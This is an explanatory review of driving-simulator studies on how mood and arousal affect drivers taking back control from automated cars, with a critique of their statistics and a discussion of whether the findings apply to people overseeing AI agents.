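# Mood, arousal and taking back control: does the driving evidence apply to people who oversee AI agents?

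## Takeovers, mood and arousal: the basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or using a browser. Its overseer is the person responsible for watching it and for approving, stopping or correcting what it does. Sometimes the overseer has to stop the agent and take over. Driving researchers have studied a similar handover, from an automated car back to its driver, and some have asked whether the driver's mood and arousal (how activated or calm the driver is) affect how well the driver takes over. There is little evidence on this, and it is mixed. Only parts of it apply to overseeing AI agents, which often involves a different kind of difficulty from driving.

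### A car at roadworks, an agent at the delete command

The driving research concerns cars with conditional automation. SAE, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from none at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. Conditional automation is Level 3, at which the driver may stop watching the road but has to take over on request. FAME's *Level 3* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, adds that the system does the whole driving task only within the conditions its makers designed it for, and that the driver must also respond to failures elsewhere in the vehicle that affect driving. The alert that calls the driver back is the takeover request. SAE's *automated driving* summary sheet calls it a "request to intervene" and says the driver should respond promptly.

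Padeanu (2026) reported in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW left its Level 3 system off the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, though it is still developing the technology. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German trade publication Autohaus, reports that Mercedes is also stepping back for now. Meanwhile, 蔺 (2026) reports in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* that China has published a mandatory safety standard, due to take effect in July 2027, which requires Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is able to take over. Carmakers selling Level 3 cars in China will therefore soon have to measure something about the driver's state, whether or not the research is ready.

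A driver might be watching a film while the car drives itself along a motorway. Cones close the lane ahead, and the system can't handle the layout. A voice says "takeover" and a symbol of red hands on a steering wheel lights up. The simulator experiment in *Examining the effects of emotional valence and arousal on takeover performance* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), which produced the field's best-known result, used this kind of alert and included a construction zone among its hazards.

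*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and describes the usual timeline of a takeover. The car detects a situation ahead that it can't handle, sounds an alert and may begin to slow down. The driver stops watching the film, looks back at the road and makes a first deliberate input, which researchers usually detect as more than 2 degrees of steering or 10% of brake travel. Takeover time is the time from the alert to that input. Some studies measure only until the hands touch the wheel, but Liang and colleagues chose the deliberate input because grabbing the wheel is closer to a reflex.

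In driving, the time budget runs from the alert to the moment when the car, keeping its speed and lane, would reach the situation that its system can't handle. Liang and colleagues split it in two:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Studies often use a time budget of seven seconds. A driver who needs three seconds to respond then has four left to finish the manoeuvre. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 194 metres in seven seconds.

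A coding agent is freeing up disk space on a company's server. It has classed a folder as temporary files and is about to delete it, but the folder holds the only copy of last month's orders. The overseer is answering email in another window. Because no alert may ever come, the time budget for an agent needs a broader definition: the time between the first sign that a takeover is needed and the moment when nobody can prevent the harm. This can be as long as the overseer likes if the set-up holds the command for approval, or close to zero if it lets the command run.

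### Five steps

Both takeovers break into the same five steps.

| Step | Car at roadworks | Agent about to delete files |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hear the alert and look up from the film | Spot the deletion, in a prompt or in the running log |
| Understand | Find the closed lane and the traffic beside it, and judge how far off they are | Work out what the folder holds and whether a copy exists |
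| Decide | Brake or change lanes, and choose when | Allow the command, block it or stop the whole job |
| Act | Steer, brake | Reject the command or shut the agent down |
| Recover | Settle the car in its new lane at a sensible speed | Restore what is missing, check the agent's earlier actions, then restart it or finish by hand |

The opening steps draw on Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness, which *Assessing Drivers' Situation Awareness in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) applies to driving. The model has three stages: perceiving the elements of a scene, interpreting them, and projecting what they will do next. Perceiving corresponds to "notice", and the other two make up "understand". In this model, people's goals and expectations guide their attention, which matters for anyone whose job is to watch for something that rarely happens.

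Real takeovers don't always follow the order in the table. A startled driver may brake before understanding anything. The standard measures also combine steps. Takeover time includes every step from noticing to the start of acting, so if drivers in a bad mood take a second longer, that measure alone can't show whether they were slow to look up, make sense of the road or choose what to do.

The car's alert relieves the driver of nearly all the noticing, provided the driver can hear or see it. It also settles half of the decision, because the driver no longer has to judge whether to take over, only what to do next. The driver still has to understand the situation. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) points out that a driver who gets an alert must quickly grasp it, find the reason for it and judge how urgent the situation is. The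 driver must also act and recover, although a car that slows down by itself makes both easier.

*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour* contrasts this with a driver who chooses to switch the automation off, drawing on an existing picture of the road, the traffic and their own comfort. An overseer who stops an agent without any prompt also does so by choice, but may have been reading email for ten minutes and have no such picture, a combination that the roadworks case doesn't include.

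### Valence and arousal

Most of the driving studies describe feelings with two numbers, valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Arousal is how activated or calm the person is, whether the feeling is pleasant or not, so terror and delight can both score high on it.

The scheme comes from the psychologist James Russell. Most of Russell's colleagues treated sadness, anxiety, anger and so on as six to twelve separate dimensions, each varying independently of the rest. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, argued that feelings sit instead around a circle, with pleasure at 0°, arousal at 90°, displeasure at 180° and sleepiness at 270°. To test this, Russell had 36 students sort 28 feeling words into eight categories and worked out an angle for each word from where the students put it. The cosine of the angle then gives the word's valence and the sine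 gives its arousal, both on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Word | Angle | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 7.8° | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Excited | 48.6° | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Tense | 92.8° | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| Sad | 207.5° | −0.89 | −0.46 |
| Sleepy | 271.9° | 0.03 | −1.00 |
| Calm | 316.2° | 0.72 | −0.69 |

The two axes divide the circle into four quadrants, which researchers usually label with one word each: happy (pleasant, activated), angry (unpleasant, activated), sad (unpleasant, deactivated) and calm (pleasant, deactivated). A researcher who induces all four states can separate the effect of valence from the effect of arousal.

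"Happy" is a slightly misleading label for the pleasant, high-arousal corner, though. In Russell's data it has almost no arousal, so "excited" would be a better name. LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams (2024) also argue, in *There is no happiness in positive affect*, that happiness is close to pure pleasantness. A cheerful film may therefore please people without making them more alert, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

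LaRowe and colleagues also warn that the term "positive affect" is easy to misread. "Affect" covers moods, emotions and other pleasant or unpleasant feelings, but in one popular version of the circle, with the axes turned by 45 degrees, "positive affect" means pleasant *and* activated. In the random sample of articles they checked, over half of those that relied on this version showed signs of misreading the term as pleasantness in general.

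Two numbers also don't fully describe how a person feels. When 343 students rated their own feelings, the two main dimensions accounted for 45.8% of the variation in their answers. When Russell allowed five dimensions in the analysis, "sleepy" and "angry", two of the states one would most like to know about in a driver, each came out as a separate dimension.

### Mood, emotion, stress and sleepiness

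Studies of takeovers use these words loosely, and people who read them together need to know which state each one actually produced.

Lane (2026), in *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion*, draws on work by Beedie and colleagues, who compared more than 100 academic definitions with written answers from 106 people. Lane says an emotion is short and has an identifiable cause, while a mood lasts longer and has no clear one. *Frontal EEG Asymmetry of Mood*, a short review, uses the same work but sets duration aside, because people judged emotions both shorter and longer than moods. Both accounts include cause, so it is probably the safer test. By this test, an overseer who is irritated because the agent broke something is feeling an emotion, while one who feels flat all afternoon and can't explain why is in a mood. A sad film shown just before a takeover produces something closer to an emotion, because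 the viewer knows what caused the feeling, so the result is weak evidence about moods that last all day.

Stress usually means the unpleasant, activated state of a person under pressure. Researchers often infer it from heart rate, but excitement raises heart rate too. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, reproduced in full in *Auditive beta stimulation as a countermeasure against driver fatigue*, runs from 1, "extremely alert", to 9, at which the person is fighting sleep. Liang and colleagues separate sleepiness from fatigue, a broader exhaustion that can come from hard mental work or from long, boring monitoring. An overseer at the end of a shift can be exhausted without being close to falling asleep.

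*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes an experiment based on the suspicion that stress and sleepiness are not opposite ends of one arousal scale. The researchers woke drivers from a nap for a takeover and measured their sleepiness and heart rate separately. They expected the drivers' brains to still be slow from sleep while their hearts were already racing, a difference that a single arousal score would average out.

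### The Self-Assessment Manikin

Most of the driving studies measure valence and arousal with the Self-Assessment Manikin, which shows a row of five cartoon figures for each scale. A person marks a figure or the gap between two figures, which makes nine points, as *When Dark Humor and Moral Judgment Meet in Sacrificial Dilemmas* explains. The valence scale runs from a frown at 1 to a smile at 9, with 5 as neutral. The arousal scale runs from a relaxed, sleepy figure with its eyes closed to an excited, wide-eyed one, according to *Emotional Impact of Graphic Health Warnings on Tobacco Packaging*. A third scale, for how much in control the person feels, uses a figure that grows from tiny to huge. Du and colleagues asked only about valence and arousal, although feeling in control sounds relevant to a takeover.

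The manikin's main advantage is speed, because it takes three judgments where an older questionnaire needs 18 ratings. Bradley and Lang (1994), in *Measuring emotion*, compared the two and found that they agreed closely on pleasure and arousal. The manikin also requires no reading, but like any self-report, it assumes that people know what they feel.

For studying takeovers, the arousal scale is weakest at its low end, where it can group calm people with sleepy ones. The version in *NEVi*, a set of emotional videos with viewers' ratings, puts "relaxed", "calm", "dull" and "sleepy" together at 1. A driver soothed by pictures of trees and a driver who slept three hours could both mark a 2, but they probably wouldn't take over equally well. A rating also describes how the person felt when giving it, and a loud alert can change arousal within a second.

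### When a driving result would carry over

A finding about drivers should hold for overseers only if three things are true.

The driving evidence applies to overseers only if the same step limits performance in both jobs. The driver at the roadworks has a few seconds at most, so a state that speeds up the response could prevent a crash. The overseer whose software has paused the delete command can take as long as needed, and is more likely to fail by misunderstanding what will be deleted because the folder's name looks harmless. A faster reaction wouldn't correct that misunderstanding, and might only lead the overseer to approve the deletion sooner.

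The state also has to act on that step in the same way. Suppose a good mood makes lane changes smoother. It might also help an overseer reading a log if it works by helping the driver take in more of the scene, but not if it works by loosening the driver's grip on the wheel. The steering data would look the same in both cases, so a researcher needs some evidence about the mechanism as well as the result.

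Finally, each outcome that the driving researchers measured needs a counterpart in the overseer's work. Takeover time has an obvious one. Minimum time to collision, which is the closest that two vehicles come to crashing, in seconds, roughly corresponds to the time left before the deletion became irreversible. Smoothness is harder to match, because driving researchers measure it by how sharply the car accelerates or jerks, and it isn't clear what a smooth cancellation of a command would be.

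Liang and colleagues found that driving researchers have no generally accepted standard for a good takeover, and they cite a dispute over minimum time to collision. Some researchers treat a longer time as a sign of a good takeover. Others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, so the same driver can look safe on one measure and rough on another. Liang and colleagues also warn that takeover times in simulators can differ substantially from those in real cars, so some of these results may not apply to real driving.

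## The 2020 driving-simulator experiment

Du and colleagues knew of no earlier research on emotion and takeovers, so they based their predictions on studies of ordinary driving. In most of those studies, drivers in a pleasant state controlled the car better, although in one experiment people kept their lane worse with happy music than with sad music. The researchers predicted that pleasant feelings would make takeovers smoother, more comfortable and less likely to end in a collision, on the theory that such feelings widen attention and bring more possible actions to mind. Highly aroused drivers had also reacted faster to hazards, but the researchers expected this advantage to shrink or vanish in a takeover, because the alert makes every driver look up.

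### Eight film clips and four hazards

The 32 participants were university students with an average age of 21.4, and each received $30 for a session of 60 to 75 minutes. They sat at a desk with a Logitech steering wheel and pedals, facing a 32-inch monitor showing the road. The simulated car drove itself in the right-hand lane. A tablet to the driver's right played film clips, and the researchers assured the drivers that they could concentrate on the clips until an alert came.

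The experiment used two four-minute clips to try to produce each state. The sad clips were death scenes from *The Champ* and *Finding Neverland*, and the clips for anger were shootings from *Schindler's List* and *Cry Freedom*. The happy clips showed a man receiving God's powers in *Bruce Almighty* and a boy declaring his love in *Big Fish*. The calm clips showed a screensaver of city scenes, then trees and flowers.

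The alert sounded near the end of each pair of clips, when the car was four seconds away from a construction zone, a cyclist in the lane, a police car on the shoulder or a swerving vehicle. The driver was supposed to move into the left lane. Afterwards, the driver handed control back to the car, recalled the clips and used the Self-Assessment Manikin to rate how they had felt. Each driver did this four times, once per state. The order of the states followed a Latin square, in which each state comes first, second, third and fourth equally often, so that practice doesn't favour any of them.

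Four seconds is very short notice. At the speed limit of 35 mph, the car covers about 63 metres in that time. Liang and colleagues list studies that recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Three of these studies compared four seconds with seven or eight, and all three recommended the longer budget. The experiment therefore tested a near-emergency, and its results may not apply to drivers who have more time.

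### Four measures

The researchers measured takeover time using the usual threshold of 2 degrees of steering or 10% of pedal travel. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers and found steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees, so takeover times from different laboratories are hard to compare.

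The other three measures concern takeover quality. They cover the stretch from the alert until the centre of the car crossed into the next lane. The first is maximum resulting acceleration, which combines braking or speeding up (longitudinal) with swerving (lateral):

maximum resulting acceleration = the highest value over time of √(longitudinal acceleration² + lateral acceleration²)

A driver who brakes at 4 m/s² while swerving at 3 m/s² has a resulting acceleration of 5 m/s². Cao and colleagues, from the same research group, mistakenly call this a geometric mean. A geometric mean would be zero for a driver who braked in a straight line, however hard they braked.

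Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a jolt. The researchers combined the jerk in its two directions with the same formula and took the maximum. For both acceleration and jerk, they took a smaller maximum to mean a better takeover.

The last measure was minimum time to collision. The researchers divided the gap between the car and the hazard by the speed at which the gap was closing, and took the lowest value during the manoeuvre.

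Five takeovers ended in a crash. The researchers gave these no minimum time to collision, and they calculated the other quality measures over a longer period, until the driver switched the automation back on.

### The results

One driver hadn't followed the instructions, so the analysis covers 31 people and at most 124 takeovers. Du and colleagues sorted these takeovers by the drivers' own ratings rather than by the film. Someone who found the *Bruce Almighty* clip unpleasant therefore counted as being in an unpleasant state. They dropped any takeover with a neutral rating, a 5, on either scale. These are the averages, each with its standard error, which indicates how far chance might have shifted it:

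| State | Takeover time (s) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Maximum jerk (m/s³) | Minimum time to collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad (unpleasant, low arousal) | 1.88 ± 0.09 | 6.56 ± 0.75 | 113 ± 18 | 0.98 ± 0.15 |
| Angry (unpleasant, high arousal) | 1.69 ± 0.07 | 6.14 ± 0.81 | 115 ± 21 | 0.77 ± 0.15 |
| Calm (pleasant, low arousal) | 1.79 ± 0.07 | 5.85 ± 0.62 | 94 ± 17 | 0.72 ± 0.12 |
| Happy (pleasant, high arousal) | 1.88 ± 0.16 | 3.95 ± 0.79 | 42 ± 16 | 0.67 ± 0.15 |

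The researchers analysed each measure with a mixed linear model, a form of regression that accounts for repeated measurements of the same person. In each model, they tested the effects of valence and arousal, and whether the effect of one depended on the other (their interaction). The p value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the state had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below .05.

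| | Valence | Arousal | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | F(1, 57) = 0.04, p = .84 | F(1, 76) = 0.32, p = .57 | F(1, 63) = 0.47, p = .50 |
| Maximum acceleration | F(1, 56) = 4.26, p = .04 | F(1, 77) = 3.24, p = .08 | F(1, 64) = 0.79, p = .38 |
| Maximum jerk | F(1, 55) = 6.47, p = .01 | F(1, 73) = 1.84, p = .18 | F(1, 61) = 1.71, p = .20 |
| Minimum time to collision | F(1, 57) = 1.19, p = .28 | F(1, 75) = 0.67, p = .42 | F(1, 65) = 0.31, p = .58 |

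Two of the twelve tests are significant. Both concern valence, and the differences are large if they are real. Maximum acceleration averaged 4.90 m/s² across the two pleasant states, 23% lower than the 6.35 m/s² across the two unpleasant ones. Jerk was 40% lower in the pleasant states, at 68 m/s³ compared with 114 m/s³.

Most of the gain comes from the happy state, though. Happy drivers had a maximum acceleration 2.19 m/s² below that of angry drivers, while calm drivers were only 0.71 m/s² below sad ones. For jerk, the two gaps are 73 and 19 m/s³. The gaps between calm and sad drivers are about one standard error, so they could easily be due to chance. The interaction tests, which check whether the effect of a pleasant state depends on arousal, gave p values of .38 and .20, so the data don't establish that a pleasant state helps only when the driver is also excited.

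Arousal may also have made driving smoother. Maximum acceleration averaged 5.05 m/s² in the high-arousal states and 6.21 m/s² in the low-arousal ones, a gap not much smaller than the one for valence. Du and colleagues call this a trend and say it surprised them. For acceleration, the only basis for saying that valence seems to matter and arousal doesn't is that their p values were .04 and .08, respectively.

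### How firm is the result on valence?

If emotional state had no effect and the twelve tests were independent, the probability of at least one p value below .05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides .05 by the number of tests. Valence was tested on four outcomes, so the threshold becomes .0125. Acceleration clearly fails to meet it. Jerk narrowly fails too, because an F of 6.47 with 1 and 55 degrees of freedom corresponds to a p value of about .014 (the published value of .01 is rounded). Correcting for all twelve tests lowers the threshold to .0042, and both p values are well above that.

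A Bonferroni correction for four tests may be too strict, because it overcorrects when outcomes move together, as acceleration and jerk probably do. The researchers' prediction about pleasant feelings also covered only the three quality measures, not takeover time. Correcting for three tests gives a threshold of .0167, which the jerk result meets. The finding is worth trying to replicate, but because it depends on whether one counts three tests or four, it is a weak basis for any rule about who should be driving.

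Replication is harder because jerk is an unusual measure. Cao and colleagues found maximum resulting jerk in one of the 71 papers they examined, maximum resulting acceleration in three, and minimum time to collision in 17. Jerk is also very sensitive to brief spikes. At 114 m/s³, a car would go from a steady speed to an acceleration of 6.35 m/s² in about 0.06 seconds. Some of those spikes may reflect how a desktop pedal responds more than how the driver felt.

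### What 31 drivers can show about arousal

Arousal had no significant effect on takeover time, and from this the paper concludes that the benefits of arousal do not carry over from manual driving to conditional automation. But a non-significant result can mean either that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find one. Altman (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, considers misreading non-significant findings a far greater problem than overinterpreting small but significant ones.

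High-arousal drivers took 1.79 seconds on average and low-arousal drivers 1.84, so the high-arousal drivers were 0.05 seconds faster. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard errors as if the four states came from separate groups of people, runs from about 0.26 seconds faster to 0.16 seconds slower. The experiment therefore can't rule out a difference of a quarter of a second. At 35 mph, a car travels about four metres in that time, which could determine whether it hits a cyclist.

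The small average difference also combines two opposite patterns. Angry drivers were 0.19 seconds faster than sad ones, but happy drivers were 0.09 seconds slower than calm ones. The interaction test gives no good evidence that these patterns really differ (p = .50), but it doesn't rule out a real difference either.

To show that arousal makes no practical difference, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, such as a tenth of a second. They would then need enough drivers for the whole confidence interval to fall inside that limit. To show that arousal helps less in takeovers than in manual driving, they would have to test both in the same simulator, whereas Du and colleagues tested only takeovers.

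### Smoother but not safer

The researchers also expected pleasant feelings to reduce the risk of a collision, but drivers in pleasant states came slightly closer to hitting something. Their minimum time to collision averaged 0.70 seconds, compared with 0.88 seconds in unpleasant states. This difference may well be due to chance (p = .28). Du and colleagues suggest that unpleasant feelings narrow a driver's attention and lead to abrupt braking, which keeps the car further from the hazard. If so, the rougher takeovers may have been safer in this respect.

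The two measures conflict for a mechanical reason. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) shows that if *s* is the gap and *c* the closing speed, time to collision stops falling only when the driver decelerates relative to the hazard at more than *c*²/*s*. Suppose a driver approaches stationary roadworks at 35 mph, or 15.6 m/s, and first reacts 1.8 seconds after the alert. The gap is then about 34 metres, and *c*²/*s* is about 7.1 m/s². A driver who stays in the lane has to brake that hard at once to stop the time to collision from falling. Braking a little over half as hard would still stop the car before the cones, and would score much better for smoothness but much worse for minimum time to collision. Changing lanes complicates the geometry, but doing well on both measures is still difficult with four seconds' notice.

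In *Takeover Quality*, Doubek, Loosveld and colleagues (2020) object to using maximum acceleration as a measure because it doesn't account for how critical the situation is. Hard braking is poor driving when the cones are 200 metres away, but it may be the only sensible response to a cyclist 20 metres ahead.

The five crashes make the comparison harder still. All five are missing from time to collision, the only one of the four measures that directly concerns collision risk, even though a crash is the worst possible result on that measure. They do count towards acceleration and jerk, where the impact itself may have registered as a spike. Du and colleagues don't break down the crashes by emotional state. If most of them happened to sad or angry drivers, the published averages would make driving in those states look safer than it was, and possibly rougher.

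All four groups had close calls by the standards of real roads. Wang and Zhou examined 323 real-road takeovers in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. The median minimum time to collision was 2.5 seconds and the median peak braking was 3.3 m/s². Those drivers were using Level 2 systems, which require them to keep watching the road, so they had a head start over someone looking up from a film. But the researchers had selected these takeovers as safety-critical, and the typical one was still less extreme than the average in any of the four simulator groups.

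A quick first reaction doesn't guarantee safety either. In an experiment by Louw and colleagues, drivers who had less visual information while the car drove itself took over more slowly but didn't start avoiding the hazard any later. A long takeover time did not predict a collision. On real roads, the danger often grows after the driver has reacted. In the takeovers with braking that Wang and Zhou studied, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

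Valence had a significant effect only on smoothness, the one outcome without a clear counterpart in the work of people who oversee AI agents.

### Ratings from memory, and an earlier experiment

Du and colleagues acknowledge that drivers rated the clips only after the takeover, so the takeover itself could have influenced the ratings. A driver who has just missed a cyclist by half a second may remember the clip as less pleasant than it seemed at the time. That would link rough takeovers with unpleasant feelings even if feelings had no effect on driving. The same fright should also raise arousal ratings, but rough takeovers went, if anything, with low arousal, so the distortion may be small. Comparing takeovers by clip rather than by rating would avoid the problem, because the researchers assigned the clips beforehand.

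The researchers also note that a desktop simulator only roughly imitates a car, and that every hazard called for a lane change, so the results may not hold for other takeovers, such as when the lane markings disappear. They recommend that future studies measure emotion physiologically before the takeover and track where drivers look. Without eye tracking, it is unclear whether the happy drivers took in more of the scene, as the theory predicts, or just handled the wheel and pedals more gently.

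They nevertheless suggest that a car could detect a driver's negative state and either help the driver manage it or delay handing over control. The drivers in this experiment didn't have time for such a delay.

Du, Ayoub and colleagues also used film clips to make people angry, sad, happy or calm in a smaller experiment with 24 people, presented in 2019 in *Examining the impacts of drivers’ emotions on takeover readiness and performance*. Calm drivers did best, with the lowest acceleration and jerk, the longest minimum time to collision and the highest ratings for readiness to take over. Angry drivers had the lowest readiness and drove most aggressively. In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, happy drivers were the smoothest and sad drivers had the longest minimum time to collision.

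The choice of measures may explain part of the difference, because the earlier experiment reported only longitudinal acceleration and jerk, which leave out swerving. The two experiments also may not be independent. Their designs are nearly identical and the 2020 paper doesn't cite the earlier one, so the 24 people may be among the 32. The smoothest drivers were in a pleasant state in both experiments, but they were calm in one and excited in the other.

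## Later driving studies of mood and anger

In later simulator studies, angry drivers usually controlled the car worse after a takeover. The results for pleasant moods are less consistent, because drivers who did well on one measure often did badly on another. Most of these experiments are about as small as the one by Du and colleagues, and none repeats it exactly.

### Excited drivers reacted faster but came closer

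Gu, Weng and colleagues ran the closest follow-up in *EmoTake* (2024). They mainly wanted to build a camera system that predicts how a takeover will go, but they also tested how mood relates to performance. Their 26 drivers, aged 20 to 43, sat facing a 120-inch screen while the simulated car drove itself at 60 km/h. The drivers watched video clips on a tablet for four minutes. Then, when the car was 100 metres from an obstacle, a voice told them to take over. That gave them six seconds, compared with four in the 2020 experiment.

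Drivers picked clips from a set for each state. The researchers offered *Tom and Jerry* and the variety show *Running Man* for happy excitement, *Schindler's List* and a documentary on earthquakes for fear and anger, and clips of trees and flowers for calm. The unpleasant, low-arousal state was mostly boredom, whereas Du and colleagues had used sadness. For boredom, drivers watched an online course in mathematical analysis, and one reported almost falling asleep.

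Each driver took over three times in each state. Gu and colleagues excluded one driver who hadn't followed the instructions, which left 300 takeovers by 25 people.

Drivers in a more pleasant state tended to have a shorter minimum time to collision (r = −0.16, p < .005), as did drivers with higher arousal (r = −0.14, p < .02). Both correlations are weak, since r runs from −1 to 1 and its square, the share of variation that two measures have in common, is under 3% in each case. Among the four states compared, the excited, happy drivers came closest to the obstacle. They differed significantly from the calm drivers and the bored ones but not from the angry or frightened ones, so arousal may have mattered more than pleasantness.

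This result fits the 2020 averages, in which happy drivers also came closest to the hazard, though that difference may have been due to chance. Researchers still sometimes cite the 2020 experiment as evidence that pleasant moods make takeovers safer. *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Hajian, Abedi and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment's takeovers in pleasant states as "smoother and safer".

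The two experiments produced different results for smoothness and reaction time. Du and colleagues found less acceleration and jerk in pleasant states, but Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in either. Gu and colleagues' excited, happy drivers also reacted significantly faster than the angry drivers and the calm ones, whereas happy drivers tied for the slowest average in Du and colleagues' 2020 experiment. Gu and colleagues timed the press of a button on the steering wheel, which a driver can do before understanding anything about the road. They also sorted the times into three bands (up to 1.22 seconds, up to 2.10 seconds, and longer) before comparing the states, which discards detail.

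Observers rated each takeover from 1, a collision or loss of control, to 5, a perfect performance. They gave the excited, happy drivers lower ratings than the angry or frightened ones. This would contradict the idea that a good mood improves takeover quality, but the statistical evidence is weak. Gu and colleagues report χ²(3) = 6.24 and p = .041 for the overall comparison of the four states, but that χ² value corresponds to a p value of about .10, which is not significant.

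Gu and colleagues suspect that excited drivers were more absorbed in their clips. The happy drivers did report being ready to take over less often than the angry ones. But feeling ready was a poor guide to performance. Drivers reported being unready in about 75% of all takeovers, yet observers gave 58% of takeovers one of the two highest ratings. If absorption is the explanation, the cartoon caused the problem more than the mood did, and a driver who is happy about a pay rise might take over well.

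The drivers again rated their state only after each takeover, so their ratings may partly reflect the alert. Hajian and colleagues filmed 18 healthy older drivers and five with cognitive impairment, used software to estimate valence and arousal from their faces, and found that both changed significantly during takeover requests. A fright during the takeover would produce the opposite of the link that Gu and colleagues found with valence, so it can't explain that link, but it could have produced the whole correlation between arousal and time to collision.

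Gu and colleagues recommend that cars calm excited drivers by showing them scenery. In their data, calm drivers reacted more slowly than excited ones and turned the wheel furthest, which the researchers call a radical change of direction. The recommendation therefore depends on treating time to collision as the most important measure.

### A second dataset from the same group

*ViE-Take* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 252 takeovers by 21 drivers, collected with the same simulator, speed and warning distance as the earlier study. Three people worked on both papers. Valence again correlated negatively with minimum time to collision, but more strongly (r = −0.24, p < .005).

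Wang and colleagues link this negative correlation to a positive influence of emotion on safety, which seems to be a mistake. The correlation means that drivers in a more pleasant state came closer to colliding, and Gu and colleagues had treated the same pattern as a sign of higher collision risk.

Observers did tend to give good ratings to drivers in one pleasant state, calm. They gave the worst ratings, including some for collisions, to drivers in the two unpleasant states. Calm drivers also reported being ready most often, and 42% of their reaction times were in the fastest band, while 27% of bored drivers' reaction times were in the slowest. Wang and colleagues suggest that drivers in unpleasant states reacted too slowly to have enough time for a good takeover, but they did not test whether chance could explain these differences.

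The ratings in *ViE-Take* conflict with those in *EmoTake*, where angry drivers got better ratings than happy ones. The reaction times also conflict. Calm drivers reacted more slowly than excited ones in *EmoTake* but had the largest share of fast reactions in *ViE-Take*.

These conflicts are odd because the two datasets may share drivers. Reaction times in both have a mean of 1.66 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.44. The figures for agreement among the four observers match to three decimal places, and the clips for each state last the same number of minutes. But at least one driver in *ViE-Take* wasn't in *EmoTake*, because all 21 drivers in *ViE-Take* were aged 23 to 29 and *EmoTake* had only 20 drivers between 20 and 30. The two papers also describe different training (20 minutes in *ViE-Take*, six in *EmoTake*) and different payments. Some of the data or figures appear to be shared,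 so the two correlations with time to collision shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

*ViE-Take* also shows how hard it is to produce a particular mood. The clips meant to make drivers feel excited and pleased did so in 85% of the women's takeovers but only 47% of the men's. In another 42% of the men's takeovers, the driver reported feeling pleasant but calm. Sorting takeovers by clip would count these calm drivers as excited. Sorting by the driver's own rating avoids that error, but only if the takeover hasn't changed the rating.

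### Twelve takeovers by one driver

Both teams calculated their correlations as if every takeover came from a different person. In *EmoTake*, 25 people drove 12 times each.

If one driver always brakes late and also tends to choose high numbers on the valence scale, that driver contributes 12 takeovers in which a pleasant state goes with a short time to collision. Because all 12 reflect the same coincidence about one person, treating them as independent observations overstates the sample size and makes the p value too small.

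The size of the error depends on how much drivers differ from one another. The variance of the estimated relationship is larger than the simple test assumes by a factor of roughly

1 + (*m* − 1) × *a* × *b*

where *m* is the number of takeovers per driver, *a* is the share of variation in mood ratings that comes from stable differences between drivers, and *b* is the same share for time to collision. Suppose that *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.5. With 12 takeovers per driver, the factor is 2.65, so 300 takeovers carry about as much information as 113 independent ones. A correlation of −0.16 would then have a p value of about .09. The stronger correlation in *ViE-Take* would still be significant, at about .02.

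Those values of *a* and *b* are only an illustration. Every driver went through all four states, so average mood may have differed little between drivers, and the correction for that would then be small. But the three takeovers in each state came one after another, with similar clips and a similar amount of practice, so they may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to mood.

The mixed model that Du and colleagues used allows for this repetition, as would averaging each driver's results before comparing them. Gu and colleagues ran paired t-tests, which can also allow for it, but they seem to have paired individual takeovers rather than driver averages. They report t = −2.4 and p < .02 for arousal, but the same t from 25 driver averages would give a p value of about .024.

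They also tested two ratings against nine outcomes, 18 correlations in all. A Bonferroni correction would set the significance threshold at .0028. The correlation between arousal and steering angle (r = −0.21, p < .001) meets that threshold, though this doesn't account for repeated takeovers. The p values for time to collision are published only as below .005 for valence and below .02 for arousal, so they don't show whether either correlation meets it.

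### Happy drivers understood less of the road

In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (2023), Zieger, Dong and colleagues measured how much drivers understood, which speed and smoothness cannot show. They asked 48 students, in three groups of 16, to write for 12 minutes about a happy memory, a memory that made them angry, or their schedule for the previous day. During the drives that followed, a small robot beside the driver announced hazards and sometimes suggested that the driver take over.

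The researchers paused each drive twice and asked the driver what they could see, what was happening and what would happen next. These questions follow the three stages of Endsley's model of situation awareness.

| Share of points scored | Happy | Angry | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the scene | 70% | 86% | 88% |
| Understanding it | 40% | 68% | 65% |
| All three stages together | 52% | 72% | 71% |

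The happy group scored significantly lower than both other groups on perception, understanding and the overall score. The happy group scored 46% on predicting what would come next and the angry group scored 62%, but the difference among the three groups fell just short of significance (p = .064). The gap was widest for understanding, the step at which an overseer deciding whether to allow a paused command is most likely to fail.

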